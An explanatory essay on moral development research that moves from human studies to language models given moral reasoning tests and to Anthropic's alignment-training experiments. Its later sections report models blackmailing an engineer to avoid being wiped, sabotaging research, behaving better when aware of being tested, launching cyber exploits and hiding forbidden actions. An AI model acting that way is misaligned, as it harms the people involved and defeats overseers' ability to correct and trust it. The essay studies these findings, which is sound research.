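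Moral development only weakly predicts whether offenders will reoffend. Eveline van Vugt and colleagues, in *Moral Development and Recidivism* (2011), combined 19 studies of offenders and found a correlation of 0.11 between more mature moral development and not reoffending. If half of a group of offenders reoffended, this correlation would mean reoffending rates of roughly 45% in the more mature half and 55% in the less mature half.

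If Rest's four-component model is right, moral judgement should correlate only modestly with conduct. Suppose each component succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others. A person acts well only when all four succeed, which happens 41% of the time. Even a perfect measure of judgement would then correlate with conduct at only about 0.42, and someone whose judgement became flawless would act well just 51% of the time. The same reasoning makes the model difficult to refute, because its defenders can blame any failure on whichever component nobody measured.

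Bebeau could study failures directly because a licensing board sent her 41 practitioners it had disciplined. She tested them on five measures covering the four components, and 38 had a shortcoming in at least one component. The study had no comparison group, so we don't know how many ordinary dentists would have had one too. If each measure independently flagged 20% of ordinary dentists, about 67% would have at least one shortcoming. For the expected share to match 38 out of 41, each measure would have to flag about 41%.

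The board had disciplined eight of the dentists for doing specialist work below a specialist's standard. All eight noticed ethical problems adequately but scored low on moral judgement. Some of those disciplined for insurance or Medicaid fraud seemed to have cheated to get patients treatment they needed. Bebeau attributes these frauds to an unlimited sense of responsibility for patients and to weaknesses in sensitivity or in carrying out a plan. Her account may be correct, but a dentist who had cheated an insurer would have good reason to say it was for the patient's sake. She also knew what each dentist had done when she looked for the explanation.

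Maxine Papadakis and her colleagues looked back at doctors' medical school records and found that students who had been unreliable, unwilling to improve or poorly motivated were more likely to face disciplinary action later. This evidence is more convincing because it was recorded before the disciplinary action. Differences in academic achievement were too small to matter in practice. The records did not include the students' moral principles, so we can't compare principles with these traits as predictors, but the results suggest that many professionals get into trouble through motivation and character rather than ignorance.

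Blasi thought that people act on their moral judgements when they see being moral as part of who they are. In related research at West Point, the American military academy, interviewers assessed whether cadets defined themselves mainly by their own needs or had begun to take other people's perspectives as their own. In their final year, 37% of cadets had not completed this change, and none of them had a reputation as an effective leader with peers, superiors or subordinates. Leadership isn't the same as moral conduct, but the ratings came from people who had watched the cadets at work, and few studies of moral judgement have such evidence.

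### Which comes first?

To find out whether principles or case judgement develops first, researchers would have to measure both in the same people at least three times. No published study seems to do this. The research on dental students comes close, since more than twenty classes took the DIT at entry and again before graduation. But in the programme as Bebeau describes it, the final assessment included the test of intermediate concepts and the entry assessment did not. Her comparison of beginners with final-year students on that test shows that the groups differed, but not how any student's scores changed.

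The missing study would not be difficult to run at a school like hers. Students could take both tests at the start of each year. Researchers would then test whether students with higher DIT scores in the second year improved more on the cases by the third, controlling for their earlier case scores. They would also test whether higher case scores predicted larger DIT gains, controlling for earlier DIT scores. If each score predicted later gains in the other, this would be the best evidence yet for the co-development claim, though a third factor, such as growing interest in the work, might still explain both gains.

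The closest study followed students at Alverno College in Wisconsin for ten years and was carried out by Marcia Mentkowski and her colleagues. The students' moral reasoning improved during college, and the improvement lasted for at least five years afterwards. Their scores on a broader measure, based partly on essays, rose after they left college. This measure assessed how far they had integrated their sense of themselves, including their moral commitments, across different parts of their lives.

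Alverno students appear to have developed their principles before they learned to live by them, but this order may reflect when they had the chance to learn each. Alverno deliberately taught and assessed reasoning, while many situations that required graduates to combine their values with a job and a family came later. The second measure also doesn't test whether people judge particular cases well.

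## Language models given moral development tests

Since 2023, researchers have given several of these tests to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Companies train these models to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, then train them further on judgements about which of their answers are better. The text almost certainly includes many discussions of the Heinz dilemma, so a high score may mean that a model can work through a moral problem, or only that it reproduces the way people write when they do.

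### The Defining Issues Test in 2023 and 2024

Tanmay, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test*, gave seven models five of the DIT's original stories and four new ones. They left out the original story about a doctor and a suffering patient because most models would not answer it. They presented each story in 48 versions, with the questions and choices in different orders. Picking questions at random would give an average P score of 30.56. GPT-3 scored 29.84, and often picked questions 1, 3, 5 and 7, whatever they were about. GPT-4 scored 55.68, which Tanmay and colleagues compared with graduate students' scores, and the other models scored about as well as college students or average adults. In a brief trial of the shorter behavioural version of the DIT, *Potential Benefits of Employing Large Language Models in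 Research in Moral Education* (2023) found ChatGPT comparable with undergraduates.

In *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?*, Khandelwal, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) gave three of the models the same nine stories in up to six languages. GPT-4's score fell from 55.68 in English to 42.39 in Hindi, and ChatGPT's fell from 48.09 to 25.63, which is below chance. On the Heinz dilemma alone, GPT-4 scored 64 in English, 34 in Chinese and 27 in Hindi. People's moral choices also shift somewhat when they read a dilemma in a foreign language, but ChatGPT's fall from adult level to below chance looks more like trouble with Hindi than a change of principles. The researchers' use of machine translation may have added to the fall.

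Scores also varied widely within one language. In English, GPT-4 scored 87 on the story about a censored school newspaper but only 31 on the one about an escaped prisoner, where chance would give 25. All the models chose the answer that an employer should hire a minority applicant despite local prejudice, but they mostly ranked reasons of personal interest highest. These models are now long out of date, but their unevenness is still relevant because the next large study reported almost the opposite.

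### Thirteen models and six dilemmas

For *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (March 2026), Kasat, Singh and colleagues had 13 language models answer moral dilemmas in their own words, as Kohlberg's interviewees had. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and several smaller ones, and developers have released newer models since. The six dilemmas were Heinz, the trolley problem, an overcrowded lifeboat, a doctor deciding whether to tell the truth, stolen food and a broken promise. The researchers asked for a direct answer, asked for step-by-step reasoning, or told the model to respond as a moral philosopher. They collected three responses for each combination of model, dilemma and prompt. Other language models then assigned each response to one of Kohlberg's stages.

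| Stage | Responses from the 13 models | Human figure given for comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0% | about 5% |
| 2 | 1% | about 10% |
| 3 | 3% | about 15% |
| 4 | 10% | about 50% |
| 5 | 55% | about 15% |
| 6 | 31% | about 5% |

86% of the responses were scored at Stage 5 or 6. The average stage varied little between dilemmas, from 5.28 for the stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley problem. The style of prompt made no significant difference. Larger models tended to score higher, but even the smallest, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 5.17.

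Some models also gave Stage 5 and 6 reasons for choices that Kasat and colleagues considered more typical of Stages 3 and 4, a mismatch they call "moral decoupling". It was strongest in three mid-sized models, GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and weakest in two large models trained to reason at length.

They suggest that these results reflect "moral ventriloquism", meaning that training has taught the models how mature moral reasoning sounds without the development that produces it in people. They present this as a hypothesis and accept that a model's answers alone can't prove it.

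### Do the figures fit together?

The average stage is 5.12 when calculated from the percentages in the table, but 5.44 when calculated from the averages for the six dilemmas. This gap is about as large as the whole reported difference between dilemmas. In one of the paper's charts, only GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout have Stage 4 responses, at about 11% each, and almost no responses are below Stage 4. If the chart is right, about 98% of all responses were at Stages 5 and 6, not 86%. The great majority are postconventional on either figure, so the main finding still holds.

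The human column has no clear source. Kasat and colleagues name the Moral Machine experiment as their reference distribution, but that experiment asked people whom a self-driving car should spare and did not score anyone's reasons by stage. The 5% figure for Stage 6 also looks too high for people who give their own reasons, since Kohlberg's team found hardly anyone at that stage. The gap between models and interviewees is probably real, and may be larger than the table suggests.

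Under Kohlberg's later rules, which merged Stage 6 into Stage 5, nearly every response in this study would count as Stage 5. Most of the reported differences between dilemmas, prompts and models of different sizes would then disappear, because they are mainly differences in how often the judges chose Stage 6 over Stage 5.

The evidence for "near-robotic" consistency is a statistic called the intraclass correlation. It compares how much subjects differ from one another with how much their scores vary altogether. Kasat and colleagues report values above 0.90 for every model and say that people typically fall below 0.60, again without a source. Their descriptions of the calculation conflict:

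- The main text describes a separate value for each model.
- The appendix treats the 13 models as subjects and the six dilemmas as raters, which would give one value for the whole group.
- A chart uses another variant and describes the value for DeepSeek V3.1 as notably low, although every model supposedly exceeded 0.90.

The version of the statistic in the appendix cannot show that models respond alike to every dilemma. Like an ordinary correlation, it can reach its maximum of 1 even if every model scores two stages lower on one dilemma than on another. If every model scored exactly 5 on every dilemma, the statistic would be undefined because the scores would not vary.

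The difference of 0.33 is easier to understand, but it compares averages. In the 1991 experiment by Krebs and his colleagues, adults' average scores on two of Kohlberg's dilemmas differed by only 0.03 of a stage, but more than half of the adults scored at different substages on the two. Similar averages therefore don't distinguish a model from a person. The individual models were also less uniform than the word "robotic" suggests. Claude 3.5 Haiku averaged 5.50, so if all its responses were at Stages 5 and 6, about half were at each.

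### Does uniform reasoning show a habit of speech?

Kasat and colleagues argue that a system giving identical outputs to different inputs isn't reasoning about them. But the responses they studied were alike in stage, and Kohlberg designed his stages to leave out most of what a response is about. Two responses could both be at Stage 5 even if one concerned a patient's right to know and the other a starving family's claim to food. The models' choices clearly depended on the dilemma. They nearly always favoured breaking the rule in the trolley, stolen food and promise dilemmas, nearly always favoured following it in the doctor dilemma, and were divided over the other two.

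Kohlberg's theory also predicts that a mature reasoner will reason at the same stage across the standard dilemmas. If his team had interviewed a woman who reasoned at Stage 5 about life, law and promises, they would have taken her consistency as evidence of a structured whole. Unless something else distinguishes her from a model, the same pattern can't count as evidence of understanding in her and of mere rhetoric in the model.

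The choice of dilemmas also makes the uniformity less surprising. All six are textbook conflicts over matters such as life, property and truth. The study did not include topics like drunk driving or the sale of a business, on which people's reasoning dropped sharply in the earlier experiments.

### Who judged the judges?

The judging models were trained similarly to the models they judged, so both may favour talk of dignity and rights. Kasat and colleagues compared three judges, whose average scores ranged from 5.35 to 5.47. However, two judges can give the same average while disagreeing about most individual responses. If all three overrate the same phrases, comparing their scores won't reveal the error. The researchers admit that human scorers should check the results.

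The judges also had less information than Kohlberg's raters. A phrase such as "right to life" can belong to Stage 4 or Stage 5, and the judges saw a single response with no follow-up questions to determine which.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *EMNLP*, did use human scorers. They told 14 models to act as teachers and gave them 88 dilemmas from school life, such as whether to keep a student's confidence when school rules forbid it. Nine experts voted on whether each answer was preconventional (1), conventional (2) or postconventional (3). In English, DeepSeek R1 averaged 1.97, so nearly all its answers were conventional. In Chinese it averaged 2.92. Kasat and colleagues had placed the same model at 5.33 on Kohlberg's six-stage scale, which is in the postconventional range.

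The two studies differ in their dilemmas, their judges and the role they gave the model, so we can't say which difference caused the disagreement. The role could matter, since a teacher has good reason to mention school rules. The scores that Jiang and colleagues report also show some strange patterns. In English, five models scored within 0.03 of 2.00, while the other nine scored above 2.5. One model has identical scores in English and Chinese in all five categories of dilemma, which looks like a copying error. Still, the study gives some reason to doubt that models sound postconventional in every setting.

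### Training and the missing development

Companies reward models for answers that respect people's rights and consider several points of view, and Kohlberg described his highest stages in much the same way. A model would therefore score at Stage 5 whether it had learned to reason from rights or had only learned the vocabulary. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their interpretation partly circular.

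As a partial control, they point to Qwen3-30B Coder, a programming model which they say had less moral training and has a lower average stage. But it scores 5.33 in their own list, higher than six of the other models, including GPT-4o (5.22) and the general-purpose Qwen3-32B (5.00). On these numbers, the control is slight evidence against their explanation.

These studies also compared finished models of different sizes rather than following one model's development. To see whether alignment training produces the postconventional language, researchers could test saved copies of one model from before, during and after that training. GPT-3 scored at chance in 2023, but this doesn't answer the question because it could barely follow the test's instructions.

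A model that never went through Kohlberg's stages during training could still understand its principles. If a woman came into existence as an adult, with no childhood, we would assess her moral judgement by how well she judged cases, not by how she acquired it. But we could not use Kohlberg's theory to predict her behaviour or the model's, because his evidence comes from people who did go through the stages.

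### When reasons and choices don't match

Decoupling seems like much stronger evidence for ventriloquism. If a model writes that a patient's right to decide comes first and then recommends hiding the diagnosis from him, the reason it gave isn't guiding its choice.

The study probably did not measure this, though. One chart labels choices to break a rule as "principled" and presents them as the expected result of postconventional reasoning. But in the doctor dilemma, concern for patients' rights is an excellent reason to follow the rule and tell the truth. Kohlberg scored the reasons because people at any stage can defend either choice. If the researchers counted all rule-following as lower-stage, some of the responses they classed as decoupled were coherent.

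The overall association between reasons and choices was fairly strong, at 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of the remaining mismatches may well be real. To identify them, a reader would have to check whether each choice follows from the reason given for it, whatever the stage of that reason.

The study shows that these models readily produce postconventional language about standard dilemmas. Ventriloquism remains possible, even plausible, but the study mostly doesn't test for it.

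### Which evidence about the tests carries over?

A moral development test that works for people may not work for language models, even if the models can complete it. *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* (2025) started its set of moral scenarios for models with 16 drawn from Kohlberg's interview, the DIT and Lind's test. Researchers have spent decades studying what people's answers to these tests mean, but that work does not establish what a model's answers mean.

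The trends with age and education are the evidence for the DIT that applies least to language models. Rest's group treated rising scores as evidence that the test measures development because they could relate them to years of schooling and experience, and a model has no comparable history. Newer and larger models often score higher, but this may be because they are better at following instructions, keeping track of 12 questions and giving an answer in the required form. The claim that GPT-4 reasons like a graduate student is therefore too strong, since the finding is only that it ranked questions as graduate students do, on average, in English.

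Comprehension is easier to test in a model than in a person. Rest's participants found it too tiring to restate arguments in their own words, but a model can do so thousands of times. Today's models would probably do it very well. *Artificial Persons* (2026), a philosophical defence of the possibility that AI systems could be moral agents, says today's models can discuss the main systems of moral philosophy well enough to pass a graduate exam. This answers the worry that a high scorer may not know what "social cooperation" means. But restating arguments is what language models do best, so success at it is little evidence that the arguments affect their decisions.

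The DIT's nonsense items can be given to language models almost unchanged, and could be an easy test for ventriloquism. A model that had learned only the sound of moral argument should sometimes rank a grand but meaningless question highly. Researchers could write hundreds of new items that no model had seen in training. A model that rejected them all would be doing more than matching a lofty tone, though its rankings might still reflect what respectable people usually say.

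Whether language models' test scores predict their behaviour needs separate evidence. Among people, DIT scores predict behaviour modestly, perhaps partly because both are associated with education or a stable family. The same correlation should not be expected among models that companies have trained in similar ways. The 13 models Kasat and colleagues tested would be a poor sample for detecting a correlation, because their average scores all lie within one stage of each other.

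Whether the stories had been published hardly mattered for people, but it might matter a great deal for models, which could have seen them in training. Tanmay and colleagues therefore wrote four new ones. Khandelwal and colleagues report scores for the old and new stories separately, which allows a rough check. In English, GPT-4 averaged 55.6 on the five original stories and 55.8 on the four new ones. ChatGPT went up from 39.6 to 58.7, and Llama 2 from 38.4 to 62.0. Chance scores are about five points higher on the new stories, but that explains only a small part of the two larger increases. Familiarity with the old stories evidently didn't inflate these models' scores. However, the researchers both wrote the new questions and decided which were postconventional, so they may have made the postconventional ones easier to recognise.

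### Marking the reasoning step by step

Since 2025, several groups have built tests for models from scratch. *MoReBench* (2025) contains 1,000 moral scenarios. In some, a person asks for advice, and in others, an AI must decide what to do itself. The researchers recruited 53 people with training in moral philosophy to write marking schemes containing 23,018 criteria in total. A criterion might require an answer to mention a particular person's interests or to explain why one consideration outweighs another. Each has a weight from −3 for a critical fault to +3 for a critical requirement. A model judges whether a response meets each criterion. Unlike Kasat and colleagues, the researchers compared their model judge with human graders, and found that the two agreed reasonably well.

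The researchers mainly graded the "thinking trace", the text that many recent models write before their final answer. On average, the traces met 81% of the criteria for avoiding harmful advice but only 48% of those for logically weighing considerations against each other. (These averages are calculated from the published scores of the 14 models; the accompanying text gives 77.5% and 41.5%.) Scores were almost unrelated to the models' performance on tests of mathematics, programming or general knowledge. Smaller models often beat larger ones from the same company, perhaps because they wrote out more of their steps.

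This resembles the gap between knowing a principle and applying it. A model may identify both honesty and kindness as relevant when a friend has cooked a terrible meal, but not explain which should give way, or why. A separate set of 150 examples specified which of five moral theories to apply. Models did best with Kantian ethics (66%) and utilitarianism (65%), and worst with a theory that bases morality on bargaining between self-interested people (57%). This test measures application more directly than any of the stage scores because it supplies the principle.

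For comparison with the 48%, the researchers had experts write high-quality answers of about 500 words to 30 of the scenarios. These scored 0.53 on average, and equally good answers defending the opposite choices scored 0.55, so the marking schemes don't seem to favour one conclusion, which is a strength. The description of the scoring suggests a scale from 0 to 1, in which case even the experts earned only about half the marks.

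In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argued that the benchmark made models look worse than they are. The philosophers had listed everything they thought mattered in a case, while the models had to write an answer. A good answer need not mention everything on such a list, so Zhu and Lazar asked models to write marking schemes too. On a sample of 100 cases, three leading models covered 84% to 89% of what the philosophers had listed, although their ordinary answers had scored only about 70%.

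They also found that 44% of the philosophers' criteria broke the benchmark's rules by being too specific. After two models rewrote those criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

This is a good argument about recognising considerations, but it is less convincing about judgement, because the revised test barely distinguishes between models. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0 and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9. Small models may be that good, or the rewritten criteria may be too easy. GPT-5.4 also proposed the changes to the test it was being marked on, which further weakens the argument. Zhu and Lazar say that this kind of marking can't show whether a recommendation follows from the reasons before it, which is what decoupling puts in doubt.

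### Finding the moral problem

All these tests give the model a moral problem that someone has already identified. Bebeau's dental students had to notice the problem for themselves, and their DIT scores hardly predicted whether they would. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison with six models in *Discerning What Matters*.

The researchers began with 12 scenarios from published research. In each case, 590 people compared pairs of answers and said which was better at identifying what mattered, weighing it, giving reasons, reaching a conclusion and asking for missing information. No model did significantly worse than members of the public on any of these, and several did better, even though the researchers had picked the best human answer for each scenario.

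They then wrote 12 new scenarios, removing words that pointed to the moral issue and burying the important facts among irrelevant ones. On these, several models did significantly worse than people at identifying the important facts. The models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are no longer current, and newer ones may do better, but the reversal is still a reason for caution about any high score on a tidy dilemma. *Beyond Verdicts*, by three of the same researchers (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar), objects more generally that most evaluations check only whether models agree with human judgements on carefully prepared cases.

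Julia Haas of Google DeepMind and her colleagues made a broader version of this argument in *Nature* in 2026. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) summarises what they call the "facsimile problem", which is that nothing in a language model's design guarantees that it produces an answer by anything like the reasoning the answer presents. Haas and her colleagues recommend tests designed to disprove a model's competence. According to UAB, one co-author's university, they think it is important to have such evidence before anyone relies on a model for decisions such as who gets an organ transplant.

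### Better dilemmas

A harder test for ventriloquism would start with problems for which people give simple reasons. Asked why someone should take a taxi after a few drinks, a model might reasonably mention the risk of losing their driving licence. If it brings in universal human dignity, that looks like habit. A more useful follow-up would change the case to a quiet road with no police, then check whether the model still recommends the taxi and whether it now mentions the danger to pedestrians.

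Kasat and colleagues suggest that researchers also look for cases in which the answer that sounds most principled is wrong. The dentist with the broken file faced such a case when a nervous patient asked her to spare him the details. A speech about patients' right to information would sound admirable but override his decision. A model that answers with this speech has learned the phrase "informed consent" better than the idea that patients may decide how much they want to hear.

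Tests of intermediate concepts would suit models for the same reason. They score the choice of action separately from the choice of reason, and they require more than general support for autonomy. *Position* (2026) argues that evaluations have made progress in measuring whether models share people's values but still don't measure whether models know how norms apply in different contexts. It calls for datasets in which experts explain this. Bebeau and Thoma's method would be a starting point, but it would need new stories and a panel that included patients. Otherwise, a model could score highly by repeating some of the large amount that professions have written about themselves.

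### Changing one fact at a time

Pairs of cases can separate principle from phrasing more directly. If a researcher changes the time of the appointment in the story of the broken file, the model's advice should stay the same. If the researcher adds that the patient has asked not to hear about complications, the advice may well change. To avoid arguing over which facts matter, the researcher could first ask the model for its principle and work out which facts are relevant under it. The researcher could then vary those facts in separate conversations, so that the model can't simply repeat itself. Even someone who rejected the principle could see whether the model applied it.

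Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, used a related design but recorded what models did instead of what they recommended. They gave nine leading models simulated jobs. In the first, a model monitors a factory where a chemical leak is starting. It has been told to wait for a legal review, but the evidence suggests that only immediate action will prevent a spill. The model can enter a code to intervene or leave the decision to people. In the second job, it may try to sell an upgrade to a confused elderly customer, and in the third, it must decide how openly to answer a customer's question about data.

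The researchers varied each story in three ways:

- They rewrote it in five different wordings, keeping every relevant fact and number. The model's decisions should stay the same.
- They raised one quantity in five steps, for example from a contained leak to one that would poison a nature reserve and a nearby school. The decisions may change at some point, but shouldn't go back and forth.
- They added a fact that settled the matter, such as a manager's permission to intervene. The model should then take the option that everyone involved prefers.

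Each of the nine models completed 10,500 trials. None behaved coherently in all three jobs, and success in one job did not predict success in the next. In the most extreme case, a model nearly always took the action under one wording of a story and almost never under another with the same level of harm, a difference of 99 percentage points.

The 99-point shift should not be taken as typical, because it is the largest across 135 combinations of nine models, three jobs and five levels of harm. The first two kinds of variation also used dilemmas in which both choices were defensible. If a model rates two options about equally, a trivial difference in wording might change its choice, which is less worrying than if the wording changed its choice in a clear case. A complete rewrite can also make a leak sound more urgent even if all the facts stay the same.

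Libert and colleagues conclude that alignment, meaning fitting an AI's behaviour to human values, cannot yet meaningfully apply to current agents. Three simulated jobs seem too little evidence for that conclusion. Models look more consistent in a study by Wu and colleagues, described in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026), which used 3,302 dilemmas that grew more serious in five steps. As the dilemmas grew more serious, the strength of the models' preferences changed, but their ranking of values mostly stayed the same.

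Even so, Kasat and colleagues found that models produced much the same kind of reasoning about all the standard dilemmas, while Libert and colleagues found that models given a job to do could change their decision when only the wording changed. Ventriloquism would produce this pattern. However, the two studies tested different models, and Libert and colleagues deliberately did not measure the models' reasons. A better study would interview a model about chemical leaks, record the principle it defends, and then put the same model in charge of the factory to see whether it follows that principle.

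If a model defended sound principles in the interview but ignored them in the factory case, it would show that the ability to defend principles can exist without the ability to apply them, at least in a machine. It would not show whether the two abilities depend on each other while they are being learned, as the co-development claim holds for people. To test that, researchers would have to change what a model learns and see what else changes.

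It is also unclear how well people would do in the factory simulation. *Artificial Persons* says that leading models are already more consistent than typical people when the framing of a case changes. That is hard to reconcile with a shift of 99 points unless people are very inconsistent. Researchers could test this by giving people the same simulated jobs. A model can start afresh with each wording, but a person who read all five would notice that the story was the same and try to be consistent, so each person should see only one.

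## Does teaching a language model principles change what it does?

Researchers can give identical copies of a language model different lessons and compare what the copies do, which nobody can do with children. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published unusually detailed experiments of this kind. The lessons came from Claude's constitution, a document that describes how the company wants its models to think and behave.

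### Rules that come with reasons

Anthropic used to train Claude on a plain list of principles, including one to prefer whichever answer was least racist or sexist, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune*. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) instead mostly describes what the model should consider and lets the model weigh those considerations. Askell and colleagues grant that rules are more predictable and make it harder to talk a model into behaving badly. But rules can't cover every situation, so they keep only a few absolute prohibitions and "try to explain any rules we do want Claude to follow".

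They think unexplained rules may teach the wrong lesson. Suppose Anthropic trained Claude to recommend professional help whenever someone mentions their emotions, even when this doesn't help the person. Claude might learn that it is something that cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to, and act that way in other conversations. If Claude understood the reasons for the rules well enough, it could ideally work out the rules for itself, much as the dentist with the broken file worked out that she should mention the shadows on X-rays.

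### Bait in the emails

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether such reasons affect conduct. They mostly trained Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, or their base models. Both are now several generations old, but their initial training on text ended before Anthropic published the test, so that training can't have included descriptions of it.

The test gives a model a goal and an unethical way to pursue it. In one fictional scenario, a model handling emails learns that a man is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair, which it can use to blackmail him. Two other scenarios offer it the chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter account of the work, reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time.

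Models that chose blackmail often recognised the moral problem. One called blackmail "an ethical gray area" and went ahead because being shut down would end its work towards its goal. In terms of Rest's four components, it showed adequate moral sensitivity but bad moral judgement.

### The same choices with better reasons

Kutasov and colleagues first had Claude generate scenarios that, like those in the test, tempted the assistant to misbehave. They trained on the roughly 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant refused, but this lowered the misconduct rate only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new responses with extra instructions, for example to be transparent and to oppose deception, and removed the instructions before training. The assistant refused in these transcripts too, but it said more about its values and obligations. After training on them, the rate fell to about 3%.

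In the "difficult advice" set, the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. One user runs cybersecurity for a power grid. Staff must approve any defensive measure that might affect more than 10% of the network, and attackers are exploiting the delay. The user wants to raise the limit, although an automatic response once cut off 47,000 customers by accident. Claude declines to name a figure. It suggests automating the steps that are easy to reverse, keeping human approval for the riskier ones, and finding out whether staff could approve measures faster.

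| What the model learned from | Amount of text | Misconduct before | Misconduct after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cases like the test, with good choices | 30 million tokens | 22% | 15% |
| Cases like the test, with good choices and fuller reasons | 30 million tokens | 22% | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million tokens | 22% | about 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million tokens | 22% | about 1% |
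| Documents about the constitution, with many stories | over 300 million tokens in a similar set | 65% (blackmail only) | 19% (blackmail only) |

A token is a word or part of a word. The 1% figure for difficult advice follows from the reported 19-fold improvement on a weaker version of the set, though the summary of the results rounds it to zero.

That weaker version left out the last step in preparing the advice, in which Claude reread each answer alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote it to fit better. Without this step, the misconduct rate was 19%, hardly lower than with no training, so talking about other people's dilemmas did little without the rewriting. But the rewriting may have changed what Claude advised as well as the reasons it gave, so we can't attribute the improvement to the reasons alone.

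The advice set also consists of cases, so the comparison contrasts principles with cases less than the title suggests. The model encountered the constitution's principles in worked examples, much as Bebeau's dental students encountered principles. The set was also closer to the test than it looks, because the researchers produced it by telling Claude they were worried about an AI taking extreme action to advance its interests and asking it for relevant principles. People can give better advice than they follow, though, so moving from advising someone else to acting under pressure is still real transfer.

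### Passing the test and failing the audit

The models were also given a separate automated audit that covers a wider range of misconduct. Training on cases like those in the original test did not improve the audit results, even with 85 million tokens. The model trained on difficult advice had the best overall result on misconduct, with only about 3 million tokens. The audit is better evidence for the value of reasons than the original test, because a model can pass that test just by learning to recognise the bait.

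Something like this may have happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic did train on cases like the test. It hardly ever blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which never had that training. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, when an Anthropic team reduced Sonnet 4.5's awareness that it was being tested, its misconduct rate rose from 0% to about 8%.

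For the same reason, we should be careful with Anthropic's statement that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. Haiku 4.5 was also trained on similar cases.

### Reading about good behaviour

Training on documents comes closest to teaching principles directly. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write imitation blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts about the constitution, then trained a base model on them and afterwards on some ordinary conversations. A set of over 300 million tokens, which included some stories, reduced the rate of blackmail from over 60% to 25%. The best mixture, with more emphasis on stories, reduced it from 65% to 19%.

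In the stories, an AI behaves well and the narrator describes how it reaches its decisions. None of the stories targeted blackmail, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations. Adding about 12,000 of them to the other documents reduced misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know whether the narrated reasons caused this reduction, or whether any stories about a kind AI would have worked as well.

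The documents cut blackmail by about 71%, and the advice cut average misconduct by about 95%. The comparison is rough because the starting models and measures differed, but it makes sense that general reading helps less than worked examples on a related theme.

Models that recalled more of the constitution also blackmailed less often. Kutasov and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had partly internalised the content and not just memorised it. However, the models were trained on different amounts of text, and more training could have improved recall and conduct separately.

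Two other findings suggest that the models learned something narrower than a principle. After the training, a model answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what it believes itself. In the research scenario, Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude. A person who objects to blackmail on principle would still object to it under another name. Part of what the models learned may be how a character called Claude behaves.

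Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for this in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They trained 120 models on four behaviours in 15 contexts, such as a particular persona or set of instructions. They argue that a model has a persona shared across contexts as well as personas specific to particular contexts, and that what it learns in one context carries over more to others when the training changes the shared persona. If they are right, a model could learn a good principle but apply it only when it adopts a particular persona.

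### How far does the training carry?

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team was more pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also noted that Claude and other AI systems had directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. By then, Anthropic had been using the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* for about a year.

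The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Lindsey was summing up experience with alignment training in general, and Kutasov and colleagues also found that some of this training generalised badly. Their better methods could beat the alternatives and still fail in many situations. They say these methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

Other experiments support parts of both views. In *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) trained small add-ons for language models on texts consistent with a constitution. The texts contained no harmful requests, yet the add-ons made models better at resisting attempts to trick them into helping with such requests. But increasing the add-ons' strength also made the models less willing to help with harmless requests. Someone who applies a principle well can tell harmful requests from harmless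 ones, so part of this improvement may just be greater caution.

Training a model on good values can also have unwanted effects. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) cites a finding by Ibrahim and colleagues that training on a variety of beneficial values made models more validating and sycophantic. For example, a model trained to be kind might praise a bad business plan, which misapplies a good principle.

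Training against a specific failure can have effects beyond the cases it targets. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used and in audits with longer conversations. This counts against any general claim that targeted training doesn't generalize, although the agents were free to choose their methods and may have taught reasons as well as choices.

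### Teaching a moral theory

In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2025) tried to teach a model to follow one moral theory. They took 680 scenarios, each with two possible acts, on which human annotators had disagreed. They then used Claude Sonnet 4 to work out what a utilitarian, a deontologist (who judges by duties) and a virtue ethicist would each choose. In one scenario, a wounded enemy soldier will soon be able to fight again. The utilitarian answer was to kill him, and the other two were to refuse.

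The theories disagreed in 171 scenarios. An and Du trained copies of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 119 of these, with one theory per copy. They then tested the copies on 50 others without mentioning any theory. During training, a response earned 3 points for the theory's preferred choice and lost 1 for the other. It also earned 0.3 points for each word typical of the theory, up to 2 points.

The scores measure how strongly a model's choices favour each theory, and the three always add up to 1. The utilitarian score rose from 0.207 to 0.964 and the deontological score from 0.207 to 0.657. The virtue ethics score started at 0.586 and never rose above that.

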